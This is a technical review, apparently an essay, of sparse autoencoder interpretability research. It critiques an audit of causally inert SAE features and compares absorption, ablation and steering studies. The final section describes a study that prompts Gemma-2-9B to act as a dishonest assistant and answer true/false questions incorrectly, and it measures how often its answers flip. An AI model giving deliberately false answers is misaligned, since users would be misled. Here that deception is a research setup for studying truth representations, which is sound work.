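Bal writes in the abstract that up to 77% of the features above the 0.90 cosine threshold in a degraded SAE are causally inert. In the body of the paper, however, the 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, whatever their cosine, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold (feature 20, at 0.92). The same mismatch appears in Bal's forum post of 8 July, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026). The post's title refers to 77% of "recovered" features, while the text counts 17 of 22 features that "matched", "including one at 0.92".

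The reported precision rules out the version in the abstract. A precision of 0.11 over 22 features is 2.4 features, presumably averaged over the three seeds. If the audited SAE was typical, only two or three of its matches passed the bar, so the 17 inert matches cannot all have passed. The rate the abstract describes would be one inert match among the two or three that passed. Nearly all the others had cosines below 0.90, so a researcher who applied the bar would already have rejected them.

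Random atoms would have done about as well. As calculated earlier, the best of 128 random atoms in eight dimensions has about an 11% chance of an unsigned cosine above 0.90. The nearest random atom would also point away from the ground-truth feature about half the time, and an SAE feature whose atom points away usually won't activate. Bal does not give the signs of the 17 inert matches, so we can't tell how many are inert for this reason.

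The 9% figure does not have this problem. All 22 matches in the good SAE passed the bar, and two of them never fired.

### The deterministic rerun

Bal then packaged the audit as a reusable tool and retrained both SAEs with fixed seeds, a single processor thread and a deterministic optimiser, so anyone using the same software environment can reproduce the results exactly. This time Bal counted inert matches only among recovered features.

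| | First run, k = 4 | First run, k = 13 | Rerun, k = 4 | Rerun, k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered at 0.90 | 22 of 22 | precision 0.11 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 (all matches) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0.0 | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| Correlation of cosine with log ablation specificity | 0.657 (both SAEs) | 0.657 (both SAEs) | 0.859 | 0.471 |

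The rerun's 17% is the figure that fits the abstract's wording, and it is less than a quarter of 77%. The difference between 17% and the good SAE's 9% comes from one inert match and four unrecovered features.

The 77% and the 17% describe two very different SAEs. The degraded SAE's precision rose from 0.11 to 0.82, or 18 of 22. If 0.11 is an average over three seeds, those seeds recovered about seven features between them, so 18 in one SAE is far outside the earlier range. Bal notes that the deterministic pipeline converges to different weights, and treats the survival of the qualitative finding as an accidental robustness check. Different weights would explain a change in the counts, but not why the same configuration now produced a much better dictionary.

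The good SAE was more stable, although its median steering specificity fell to a quarter of its earlier value. Part of that drop may come from the choice of features, because the rerun's medians also include recovered features outside the 22.

Bal concludes from the two correlations that cosine is a decent proxy for causal effect in a healthy dictionary and a poor one in a degraded dictionary, where an audit matters most. The samples are small, with 21 matched pairs for the good SAE and 18 for the degraded one. By the standard approximation, the 95% intervals are 0.68 to 0.94 and 0.00 to 0.77, which overlap slightly. The correlations also cover only the pairs that fired. In the good SAE, this leaves out the inert matches, which had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but no ablation effect, and so makes cosine look more reliable than it was.

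### Two features on one axis

Bal examined the inert matches one by one and found that they all had the same cause. Feature 8's best match is atom 78, with an unsigned cosine of 0.9997. Atom 78 is also the best match for feature 1. The atom fires on every sample of feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535, and on no sample of feature 8.

The toy model stored the two features as an antipodal pair, like those in Elhage and colleagues' network. The cosine between $W_1$ and $W_8$ is −0.9998, and the output layer distinguishes the two features by sign.

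A simplified version in two dimensions shows why the match is inert. Let the offsets be zero, and let

$$W_1 = (1, 0) \qquad W_8 = (-1, 0) \qquad u_{78} = w_{78} = (1, 0)$$

When feature 1 is active at strength 0.8, $h$ is $(0.8, 0)$ and the encoder output is 0.8, so atom 78 fires and rebuilds the vector. When feature 8 is active at the same strength, $h$ is $(-0.8, 0)$ and the encoder output is −0.8. The ReLU sets this to zero, so the atom doesn't fire and ablating it has no effect. The signed cosine between $W_8$ and the atom is −1, but the unsigned cosine is 1, a perfect match.

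The good SAE's other inert match has the same explanation. Feature 5 matches atom 22 with a negative cosine, while feature 0 matches it with a positive cosine and an ablation specificity of 347. In the degraded SAE, three atoms each match both members of an antipodal pair: features 0 and 5, 1 and 8, and 2 and 4. These cases account for all five inert matches in the rerun, none of which would count as a match under signed cosine.

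Bal calls this structural inertness and argues that better training cannot remove it, because a better SAE only learns the shared axis more precisely. The same atom appears twice in the list of matches with opposite signs, so the problem is also visible without running the model.

### What reconstructs feature 8?

If atom 78 never fires for feature 8, then when feature 8 is active, either one or more other atoms rebuild the vector or the SAE fails to rebuild it. The SAE may have a second atom pointing in feature 8's direction, or it may add up several atoms that each point partly that way, which is easy with 128 atoms in eight dimensions. The SAE has lost the feature only if it fails to rebuild the vector.

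Bal's explanation is that the SAE learned one atom per shared axis. The collision does not establish this. If $W_8$ is exactly $-W_1$, then for every atom $u$ in the dictionary

$$|\cos(W_8, u)| = |\cos(W_1, u)|$$

All 128 atoms then rank identically for the two features, which must share a best match even if the SAE has a dedicated atom for each. That match is the atom closest to the axis, and it points the wrong way for one of the features. In Bal's model the pair is about 1.1 degrees from exactly opposite, so the rankings can differ slightly. Atom 78 lies about 1.4 degrees from feature 8's axis, so it would still rank above an atom that pointed 1.5 degrees away from feature 8's own direction, with a signed cosine of 0.9997.

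Knowing the second-best atom would settle the question, but Bal does not name it in the analysis of the pair. The matching code printed in the paper returns only the feature, the best atom, the unsigned cosine and the sign, so it does not report the second-best atom or the best atom with a positive sign. Bal also does not give the reconstruction error on inputs that contain only feature 8.

Features 2 and 4, the third antipodal pair, share an atom in the degraded SAE. In the good SAE, all 22 well-represented features are recovered, and neither 2 nor 4 is on the list of inert matches. If both are among the 22, each has a match that fires. A single atom that fires on only one side of the axis cannot fire for both features, so the good SAE almost certainly had a separate atom for each. It had room for separate atoms for the other pairs too.

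There is also a theoretical reason to expect two atoms. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) solved the case of data that vary along a single line, for an SAE with non-negative activations and a penalty on their total. The best dictionary never needs more than two active atoms. One is enough if more than half of the data sit at one end of the line, as with an ordinary sparse feature that is usually zero and sometimes positive. Otherwise the optimum has two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Most inputs are at zero on the axis that features 1 and 8 share, but zero lies between the two features rather than at an end, so Dorrell's result implies two atoms. The result assumes ideal activations rather than those of a trained encoder, and it does not cover TopK, so it is only a guide to what Bal's SAE should have learned.

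Experiments on two-sided axes show that spare atoms help but do not guarantee success. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from 128 axes in 512 dimensions, each of which could be active in either direction. They scored the positive and negative sides separately, using the factor that best rescales an SAE's estimate to the true value, so the ideal score is 1. A gated SAE, which decides separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, scored 0.59 on the positive side and −0.05 on the negative side with 128 atoms. With 256 atoms, enough for an opposite pair on every axis, it scored 1.02 and 1.04. An ordinary ReLU SAE with 256 atoms still failed on the negative side, scoring −2.09.

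Wieciech and colleagues also avoided Bal's ambiguity. For SAEs with non-negative activations, they searched separately for the atoms best aligned with the positive and negative directions of each axis. The same search in Bal's dictionary would show whether feature 8 has its own atom.

SAEs for real language models do learn opposite pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For each feature, they looked for a partner with an opposite encoder vector and an opposite atom, and scored the pair by multiplying the two cosines. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The score fell for rarer features, so we can't extend the result to sparse ones like Bal's.

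This inertness also depends on the activation rule. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue that non-negative activations force an SAE either to split a two-sided concept such as male and female into separate features or to lose one side. Their alternative keeps the $k$ encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One of their features is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". In such an SAE, atom 78 could fire at −0.8 for feature 8, and the unsigned match would be correct.

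Several other recovery scores for ordinary SAEs also ignore the sign. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) counts a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with at least one neuron passes a threshold, so a single neuron can count as recovering both members of an antipodal pair. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses absolute values but matches each atom to only one feature, choosing the assignment with the highest total. Two features therefore can't share an atom, but they can still be matched to atoms of the wrong sign. If a dictionary has one atom for each member of an exact antipodal pair, swapping the two atoms leaves the total unchanged, even though neither feature's matched atom then fires when that feature is active.

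### Steering in the negative direction

The inert matches behave differently under steering. In the simplified example, adding the atom at strength +1 gives $h = (1, 0)$, so output 8 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. At strength −1, $h$ is $(-1, 0)$ and output 8 is 1.

This is why Bal's first steering code, which always used the positive direction, recorded no effect on the test model with a negative match. The error would have made an antipodal match look write-inert as well as read-inert. The corrected matching code returns the sign as a separate value, and the steering function requires it.

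Steering with the correct sign raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310 and feature 5's with a specificity of 203. The three antipodal cases in the degraded SAE scored between 143 and 261. These five scores are among the highest steering scores in the audit, where the medians were 37.7 and 16.9. Ablation had exactly zero effect in all five cases. Bal concludes that a feature can be easy to steer through an atom that cannot be used to monitor it.

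The geometry nearly guarantees the steering half of this result. Subtracting atom 78 is the same as adding its reverse, which lies within 1.4 degrees of feature 8's direction, and output 8 responds to exactly that feature direction. The intervention also relies on a negative activation, which the encoder cannot produce, so the steering score reflects the vector and the toy model's output layer rather than the SAE feature's normal role.

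The result still matters because people can steer a model with a negative strength. The danger is greater for monitoring, because an alarm attached to atom 78 under the label "feature 8" would go off whenever the opposite of feature 8 appeared, and never for feature 8 itself.

### Losing a place among the top k

Bal identifies a second cause, competitive inertness, in which an SAE feature has a positive encoder output but TopK sets it to zero because at least $k$ other outputs are larger. Suppose $k = 2$ and three atoms have cosines of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.75 with the active ground-truth feature. If their encoder outputs are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, TopK keeps the second and third atoms, which together reconstruct the vector, and the best match does not fire.

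A positive match can lose its place only if training has changed the encoder vectors or the offsets enough to alter how the features rank by encoder output. If every encoder vector equalled its unit-length atom $u_j$ and all offsets were zero, an input of strength $s$ in direction $c$ would give each SAE feature an encoder output of $s\cos(c, u_j)$, so the atom with the highest signed cosine would always have the largest output and keep its place.

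A larger $k$ does not necessarily make this less likely, even though the SAE can use 13 atoms at once instead of four. With only 1.6 active inputs, it can also spread each ground-truth feature over many atoms, as in the mixed solutions that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when too many atoms were active. In that kind of dictionary, the geometrically closest atom has no special role.

Bal attributes most of the original 77% to this mechanism. In the rerun it accounts for at most one borderline match. On Linux the degraded SAE had 18 recovered features, three of them inert. On Windows, with the same software version, it had 19, four of them inert. The extra feature has a cosine of 0.924 and no antipodal partner. Bal attributes the difference to rounding, which can decide which of two nearly equal encoder outputs ranks 13th and which ranks 14th. Rounding in the last digit cannot move a finished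 cosine from 0.924 to below 0.90, so the two SAEs must have ended training with somewhat different atoms for that feature.

Apart from the antipodal matches, only two cases suggest that an atom above the 0.90 bar can point the right way and never fire: feature 20 in the first run, at 0.92, and the borderline feature on Windows, at 0.924. The two inert matches in the first run's good SAE, at cosines above 0.9999, are probably antipodal as well, since the rerun's good SAE had the same number at almost the same cosines. Neither run has a matched feature that never fires despite a cosine near 1 and a sign known to be positive.

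### How far the counts can be generalised

The rerun used one seed per SAE and 22 features, so it cannot show how the rates vary between training runs. The five antipodal cases come from only three distinct pairs, since two of the pairs appear in both SAEs, and all three pairs come from one toy model. A toy model that happened to store fewer features as antipodal pairs would have produced fewer inert matches, even if the quality of the SAE were the same.

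Bal tested firing only on inputs with a single active feature. If the 32 ground-truth features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, matching the average of 1.6 active features per input, each appears alone on about a fifth of the inputs that contain it. A competitively inert SAE feature might fire on some of the remaining inputs, where a different set of atoms competes for the 13 places. An antipodal match is less likely to do so, because feature 8 lowers atom 78's encoder output whatever else is active.

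Bal does not expect the toy model's rates to carry over to language models. Antipodal pairs may be less common there, because a residual stream has far more dimensions than the toy model, where 32 features in eight dimensions can hardly avoid sharing axes.

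## How often matches are inert in real language models

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2-small, where nobody knows the true directions. Only seven matches passed the recovery threshold, and one of them never fired. Other studies cover far more features, but most don't count failed matches.

### The GPT-2-small census

The SAE has 24,576 atoms and reads the residual stream at the input to the ninth of the model's 12 layers. The 83 concepts come from varied fields, including astronomy, law and beekeeping. Bal computed each difference of means at the last token of the eight positive and eight negative prompts, and used the lower recovery threshold of 0.5.

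To measure effects, Bal replaced the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, set the matched feature to zero and ran the remaining layers. The target was the average logit of tokens typical of the concept. Specificity compares the drop in that average with the change in the logits of the other concepts' tokens.

For 76 of the 83 concepts, no atom reached the threshold. Of the seven matches that did, one had a firing fraction of zero (14%). The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 3% to 51%. The result is compatible with both rates from the toy model's rerun (9% and 17%), but also with rates several times higher or lower.

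Eight prompts are also too few to be sure that a feature never fires. A feature that fires on 30% of such prompts would fire on none of the eight about 6% of the time.

Reading only the last token may also miss a feature that fires earlier in the prompt, where the concept appears. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured how often this happens in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the feature to zero had a non-negligible effect in 548 pairs of a feature and a task, and in 213 of those pairs (39%) the feature never fired at the final token. Bal's one inert match could be such a case, and the feature would then not be read-inert.

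The matches that passed the bar had weak effects. Their median specificity was 1.63 for ablation (95% interval 0.05 to 5.34) and 2.23 for steering (0.69 to 3.54). A specificity of 1 means the effect is no stronger on the target than elsewhere. Both intervals include 1, so the census gives no firm evidence that a typical match has a specific effect. The readout may miss real effects, though, because a prompt about beekeeping may not end where "honey" is a likely next word.

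### Atoms that match many concepts

Atom 14149 was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts. Its cosines with them ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, and some were positive and others negative. Two other atoms were nearest to five concepts each and a fourth to four, so four atoms account for more than a quarter of the concepts. If each concept had been matched at random to one of the 24,576 atoms, there would most likely have been no repeats. At least one of the seven recovered concepts was matched to atom 14149, since a cosine of 0.70 is high enough to count as recovered.

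One of the three explanations Bal leaves open is the antipodal geometry of the toy model. This can account for two concepts per atom, one at each end of an axis, but with eight concepts, at least four must lie at the same end.

Another possible explanation is that the atom matches a flaw in the concept directions, such as a sentence pattern that the positive prompts share. An atom that represents the sentence pattern would be close to every direction that includes it. Bal found more shared atoms and fewer recovered concepts in a set of 73 concepts that included the templated country prompts, so prompt wording can produce this result. The same atoms recurred in sets of 33, 48 and 83 concepts, but that doesn't rule out a flaw in the method, because Bal used the same method for all three.

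The atom may also belong to a real feature that responds to many topics, which would fire on the prompts of all the concepts it matches. The mixed signs of the cosines suggest that this isn't the full explanation. A negative cosine means that the concept's prompts contain less of the atom's direction than the comparison prompts do, so the feature cannot be detecting that concept.

### Absorption

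Many concepts in language imply others, and SAE training can then favor silencing a well-aligned feature. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that a general feature often stays silent in such cases while a more specific one carries the general feature's direction, an effect called feature absorption.

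The sparsity penalty causes it. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ a perpendicular direction for whatever else is particular to "short", both of length 1. Other S words have the activation vector $p$, and "short" has $p+q$. An SAE with the atoms $p$ and $q$ needs both features for "short". An absorbing SAE has these weights instead:

$$u_1 = p \qquad u_2 = p + q \qquad w_1 = p - q \qquad w_2 = q$$

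For an ordinary S word, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the reconstruction is $p$. For "short", $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the reconstruction is $p+q$. Both reconstructions are exact, but the total activation on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1. If the SAE's atoms must have length 1, the total falls only to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove that reconstruction is also perfect at every intermediate degree of absorption, and that total activation falls steadily as absorption increases.

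They confirmed this by training an SAE on four artificial features, one of which (the child) occurred only with another (the parent). The parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The parent's atom matched its true direction perfectly, but the corresponding SAE feature did not fire when the child was present, so its firing fraction was 80%. Bal's criterion requires a firing fraction of zero, so it would not flag this match.

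The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues gave the model worked examples of naming a word's first letter and trained a probe for each letter on the activation at the word. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). It fires on most S words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which detects variants of the word "short", fires instead.

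| | Feature 6510, "starts with S" | Feature 1085, "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of atom with the S probe | about 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Activation on "short" | none | about five times 6510's usual strength |
| Effect of ablation on spelling "short" | none | by far the largest of any feature |

Feature 1085 adds about as much of the S direction as 6510 normally would, because its high activation makes up for its low cosine. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from 1085's atom and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. A search by cosine would not have found this feature, because its cosine of 0.12 is only slightly above the 0.095 that the earlier formula gives for the best of 16,384 random atoms in this model's 2,304 dimensions.

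### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all of the letter's main features are silent on it, and one other feature meets two conditions. That feature's ablation effect must be at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's, and its atom must have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. About one in nine random directions would pass that cosine threshold, so whether a feature meets both conditions depends almost entirely on its ablation effect.

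By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already copied the letter to a later position.

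*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a projection, which multiplies a feature's activation by the part of its atom that lies along the probe direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) considers the projection more consistent across layers. But the newer rate measures which features contain the probe direction, not which ones change the output. *SAEBench* also describes an S feature that misses 5% of S words, but only as an illustration.

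A feature can be silent for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined Indonesian verbs with two common prefixes that the probe classified correctly but the letter's main feature missed. Absorption explained 1 of 84 misses for one prefix and 6 of 243 for the other. The paper attributes the rest to the model's weak encoding of these verbs' first letters. Across SAEs, the correlation between the absorption rate and the miss rate was only 0.15.

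The same paper disputes that the absorbing feature is a special case of the general one. It gives the example of a feature for "s near the start" and another for "st anywhere", which overlap on tokens such as "stasis" although neither is a special case of the other. Each absorbing feature took over only about 1% of the tokens that the main feature missed, so no single feature substitutes for the main one across those tokens.

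Absorption can also weaken a feature without silencing it. When Chanin and colleagues let their artificial child feature occur without its parent 5% of the time, the parent feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found the same weakening in trained SAEs, where stronger child activations went with weaker parent activations. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduced complete silencing but remained prone to weakening. This weakening does not show up in the firing fraction, because the feature still fires.

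Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word "absorption" for something different, in which a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapses into one shared direction. Suppose that $k$ members of the family are present, that the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature, and that the shared direction leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ per member. Separate features then cost $\lambda k$ and one shared feature costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$, so sharing is cheaper when

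$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This could lead related concepts to match the same atom, but it does not explain why astronomy and law share one in Bal's census, unless the SAE groups them as a family.

### Counting features by the size of their effect

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Layers* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) gives a much higher rate, classing 97.95% of the features that fire at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as inert. Its summary page describes these features as having "no measurable causal effect". But the rate depends on the choice of threshold, so neither the figure nor the description establishes how many features have no effect.

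The threshold was set so that 2% of the 16,384 features, or 328, would pass. Since 15,973 features fire, the inert share is $1 - 328/15{,}973$, or 97.95%. A threshold at the 90th percentile would have given about 90%. Other models have similar shares for the same reason. Under the same rule, the share is 97.86% in Llama-3.1-8B. It is lower in Pythia-410m, at 95.23%, because only 42% of its SAE's features fire.

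The comparison across dictionary widths is more informative because there Sarkar and Deka kept the threshold fixed. From the smallest width to the largest, the number of features above the threshold grew 4.35-fold (95% interval 3.86 to 4.91), while the number of firing features grew 15.6-fold. The share of firing features above the threshold therefore fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. The number above the threshold grew unevenly, with counts of 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427 at successive widths.

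This result depends on the choice of SAEs and on the threshold. The seven SAEs were matched on their average number of active features per token. In Gemma Scope's standard series, where that number varies with width, the count rose from 328 to 28,801, faster than the width. When the threshold was cut to a tenth of its value, the count grew 21-fold, and at three tenths it grew 12-fold, so the result failed the robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had preregistered. They attribute the failure to noise among small scores. An appendix to their paper reports growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure.

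The scores also come from 200 passages of general text, where any one concept is rare. To test how much this matters, Sarkar and Deka used 56 features that earlier work had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70m. On prompts about agreement, the top 5% of scores included 55 of the 56. On general text, the method found only 4% of them. A feature that scores below the threshold on general text may still matter when its concept appears, which is when the concept label applies.

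### Single-token features

Features for single words give the best evidence that geometric matches can have consistent effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared every atom with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input. They counted a feature as single-token if its highest cosine with any token exceeded 0.2 and the gap between its highest and second-highest cosines was in the top 1% for its layer. The token's embedding serves as the concept direction, so finding a match requires no prompts.

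They then ablated each feature wherever it fired and measured the logit of its token. As controls, they ablated random features with similar activations. The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers (86%), ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls did. Of the 30 layers without a significant difference, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in these tests.

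Each of the 208 tests pools the features of a whole layer, up to 328 of them, so the 86% is not a share of features. Cho and colleagues give feature-level figures for Llama-3.1-8B. All 2,872 matched features fired on their token at least once in 4,096 text sequences. Ablating the feature lowered the token's logit for 88.3% of them and changed it by more than 0.1 for 69.7%. Firing once in so much text is a much easier test to pass than Bal's eight prompts, but it rules out features that never fire.

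Most of the effects were small. The median change in the token's logit was −0.0024 for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, which lowers the token's odds by about a quarter of a percent. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. These features fire on the word they represent, and the logits at that position score the next word, so the test mainly measures whether ablation makes the model less likely to repeat the word. A feature for "Manhattan" may have many other effects that this test doesn't measure.

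In Gemma-2-2B, cosine alone did not predict the effect of ablating a feature. Across five layers, Cho and colleagues found 315 other features whose atoms had nearly the same cosine with the token's embedding as a single-token feature's atom. Ablating them had a median effect of almost exactly zero. Among 2,950 control ablations, the correlation between cosine and effect was −0.02. The single-token features differed in meeting the selection rule's second condition, a clear lead over every other token. The same comparison was not possible in Llama-3.1-8B because few other atoms had cosines that high. The closest available controls at layer 1 had a large average effect, −1.32 against −1.91 for the single-token features, so geometry may matter more there.

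The effect also depends on the SAE. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for the token "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 in a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 in a BatchTopK SAE. How important a feature looks can also depend on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest typical drop in logits, but when Cho and colleagues read a prediction directly from the ablated layer, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 98% of the model's features.

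*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found a similar contrast between features whose weights point to a coherent set of tokens and other features with atoms of similar length that fired on the same prompts. Removing the first group changed the output distribution by a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the layer. For the other features, the median was 0.0001 to 0.005.

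### The published rates side by side

| Study | Result | What the denominator counts | Bar for a match | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bal, GPT-2-small | 1 of 7 inert (14%) | Matched concepts above the bar | Cosine of 0.5 with a difference of means | Never fires at the last token of the concept's prompts |
| Chanin and colleagues | Absorption in every SAE tested | Tokens that the probe classifies correctly | Main features chosen by probing | Main features silent, and one other feature has the dominant ablation effect |
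| *A Geometric View*, Indonesian verbs | 1 of 84 and 6 of 243 absorbed | Tokens that the main feature misses | Main feature for the letter | Another feature carries the letter's direction |
| Sarkar and Deka, 16,384 features | 15,645 of 15,973 below threshold (97.95%) | Features that fire on general text | None | Estimated effect outside the top 2% |
| Sarkar and Deka, 1,048,576 features | 248,139 of 249,566 below threshold (99.4%) | Features that fire on general text | None | Same threshold as above |
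| Cho and colleagues, all layers | 178 of 208 significant (86%) | Layers | Cosine of 0.2 with a token embedding, and a clear lead over other tokens | Ablation lowers the token's logit more than in controls |
| Cho and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3% of 2,872 lower the logit | Matched features | Same as above | Direction of the change under ablation |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because their denominators count different things (concepts, tokens, features and layers). Only two of the studies, Bal and Cho et al., start from a cosine match, and they test different failures. Bal counts features that never fire. Cho et al. excluded features with fewer than five active positions from their ablation tests, so they did not test the kind of feature that Bal counts.

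## A truth probe in Gemma: aligned features against features that change answers

Cho and colleagues studied features that each stand for a single word. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a more abstract concept, truth, and compares several ways of picking SAE features for it. Removing the paper's truth direction changed 18.1% of a model's answers. Removing the 16 features whose atoms lay closest to that direction changed only about 6%, while removing a different set of 16 changed 17.6%.

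### The task and the truth direction

The task comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads a short factual statement, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and answers "True" or "False". In the deceptive version, the prompt describes the model as a dishonest assistant and includes an instruction to assess the statement incorrectly. Long and colleagues found that this instruction cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, from 98% to 16% on affirmative statements and from 95% to 44% on negated ones. Tiwari and colleagues tested the same model on 1,600 statements across six topics, using only the deceptive prompt.

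Their truth direction follows a recipe from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. It approximates each activation vector as

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Least squares gives the vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. According to Bürger and colleagues, earlier truth probes failed on negated statements because a direction fitted only to affirmative ones mixes $t_G$ and $t_P$.

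With equal numbers of true and false statements, $t_G$ is proportional to the difference of means, averaged over affirmative and negated statements. It is therefore a signal pattern rather than a set of classifier weights, so comparing it with atoms makes sense. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses another form of the same probe, which regresses the labels on the activations and so gives classifier weights.

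Tiwari and colleagues avoided a logistic-regression probe because its nearest atoms depended on an arbitrary choice of regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights). The probe classified at least 98% of its training statements correctly at every strength they tried. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, only 23 stayed in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. A researcher who labelled features by their alignment with this probe would therefore get different labels at different strengths, even though the probes were similarly accurate.

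At layer 20 of Gemma, the projection onto $t_G$ ranks a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time, even when the model is instructed to deceive. Information like this is decodable, meaning a probe can read it from the activations, but it counts as used only if the model's output depends on it.

### Two rankings of the same features

Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 in two ways. Writing $c$ for the truth direction, the first score is the alignment

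$$|c\cdot u_j|$$

For atoms of equal length, this gives the same order as the unsigned cosine. The second score measures how sensitive the answer is to each feature. Let $M(x)$ be the margin, the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", and let $g(x)$ be its gradient. Raising $z_j$ moves the activation vector along $u_j$, so the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}\right| = \mathbb{E}\,\big|g(x)\cdot u_j\big|$$

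The alignment and sensitivity rankings share 2 of their top 16 features, 7 of their top 50, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Their rank correlation over the whole dictionary is 0.10. Alignment still carries some information about sensitivity, since two random rankings would share an average of about 0.02 features in their top 16 and 2.4 in their top 200.

The top 16 are the nearest of 16,384 atoms, but their cosines may still be low because the ranking does not require them to pass a recovery threshold such as Bal's 0.5. The experiment therefore tests whether choosing the nearest atoms is a good way to find influential features, not how often near-perfect matches are inert.

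### Ablating 16 features at a time

Neither score includes how strongly a feature fires. To bring this in, Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask that selects features by their contribution to the probe's reading. The reading $c\cdot x$ is approximately a constant plus the sum of $z_j\,(c\cdot u_j)$ over all features. The mask gives each feature a weight $a_j$ between 0 and 1 and tries to reproduce the reading with

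$$\sum_j a_j\,z_j(x)\,(c\cdot u_j)$$

A penalty on the total weight pushes most of the $a_j$ towards zero, so only features that contribute a lot to the reading keep a large weight. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.20 that fires at strength 5 contributes 1 to the reading, while a feature with an alignment of 0.05 that fires at strength 60 contributes 3. The mask gives more weight to the second feature, even though the first is more aligned. In the experiment, the mask's top 16 features included only three of the 16 most aligned.

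Tiwari and colleagues then ablated each set at layer 20, at the last token of the prompt, and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". The table gives averages over five random seeds, with 600 statements per seed. The model answered "True" or "False" every time, so broken output does not explain the flips.

| Features removed | Selection uses firing strength | Selection uses the gradient | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
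|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chosen by the mask | Yes | No | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 high in both rankings | No | Yes | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 most aligned | No | No | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 with the highest gradient | No | Yes | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random | No | No | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| The whole truth direction | – | – | 18.1% | 1.00 |

The last row's change in reading follows by definition, because an activation vector without the truth direction has a reading of zero. In the run that included the whole direction, the 16 most aligned features flipped 6.8% of answers, a little over a third as many as the whole direction flipped.

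### Why the nearest atoms change few answers

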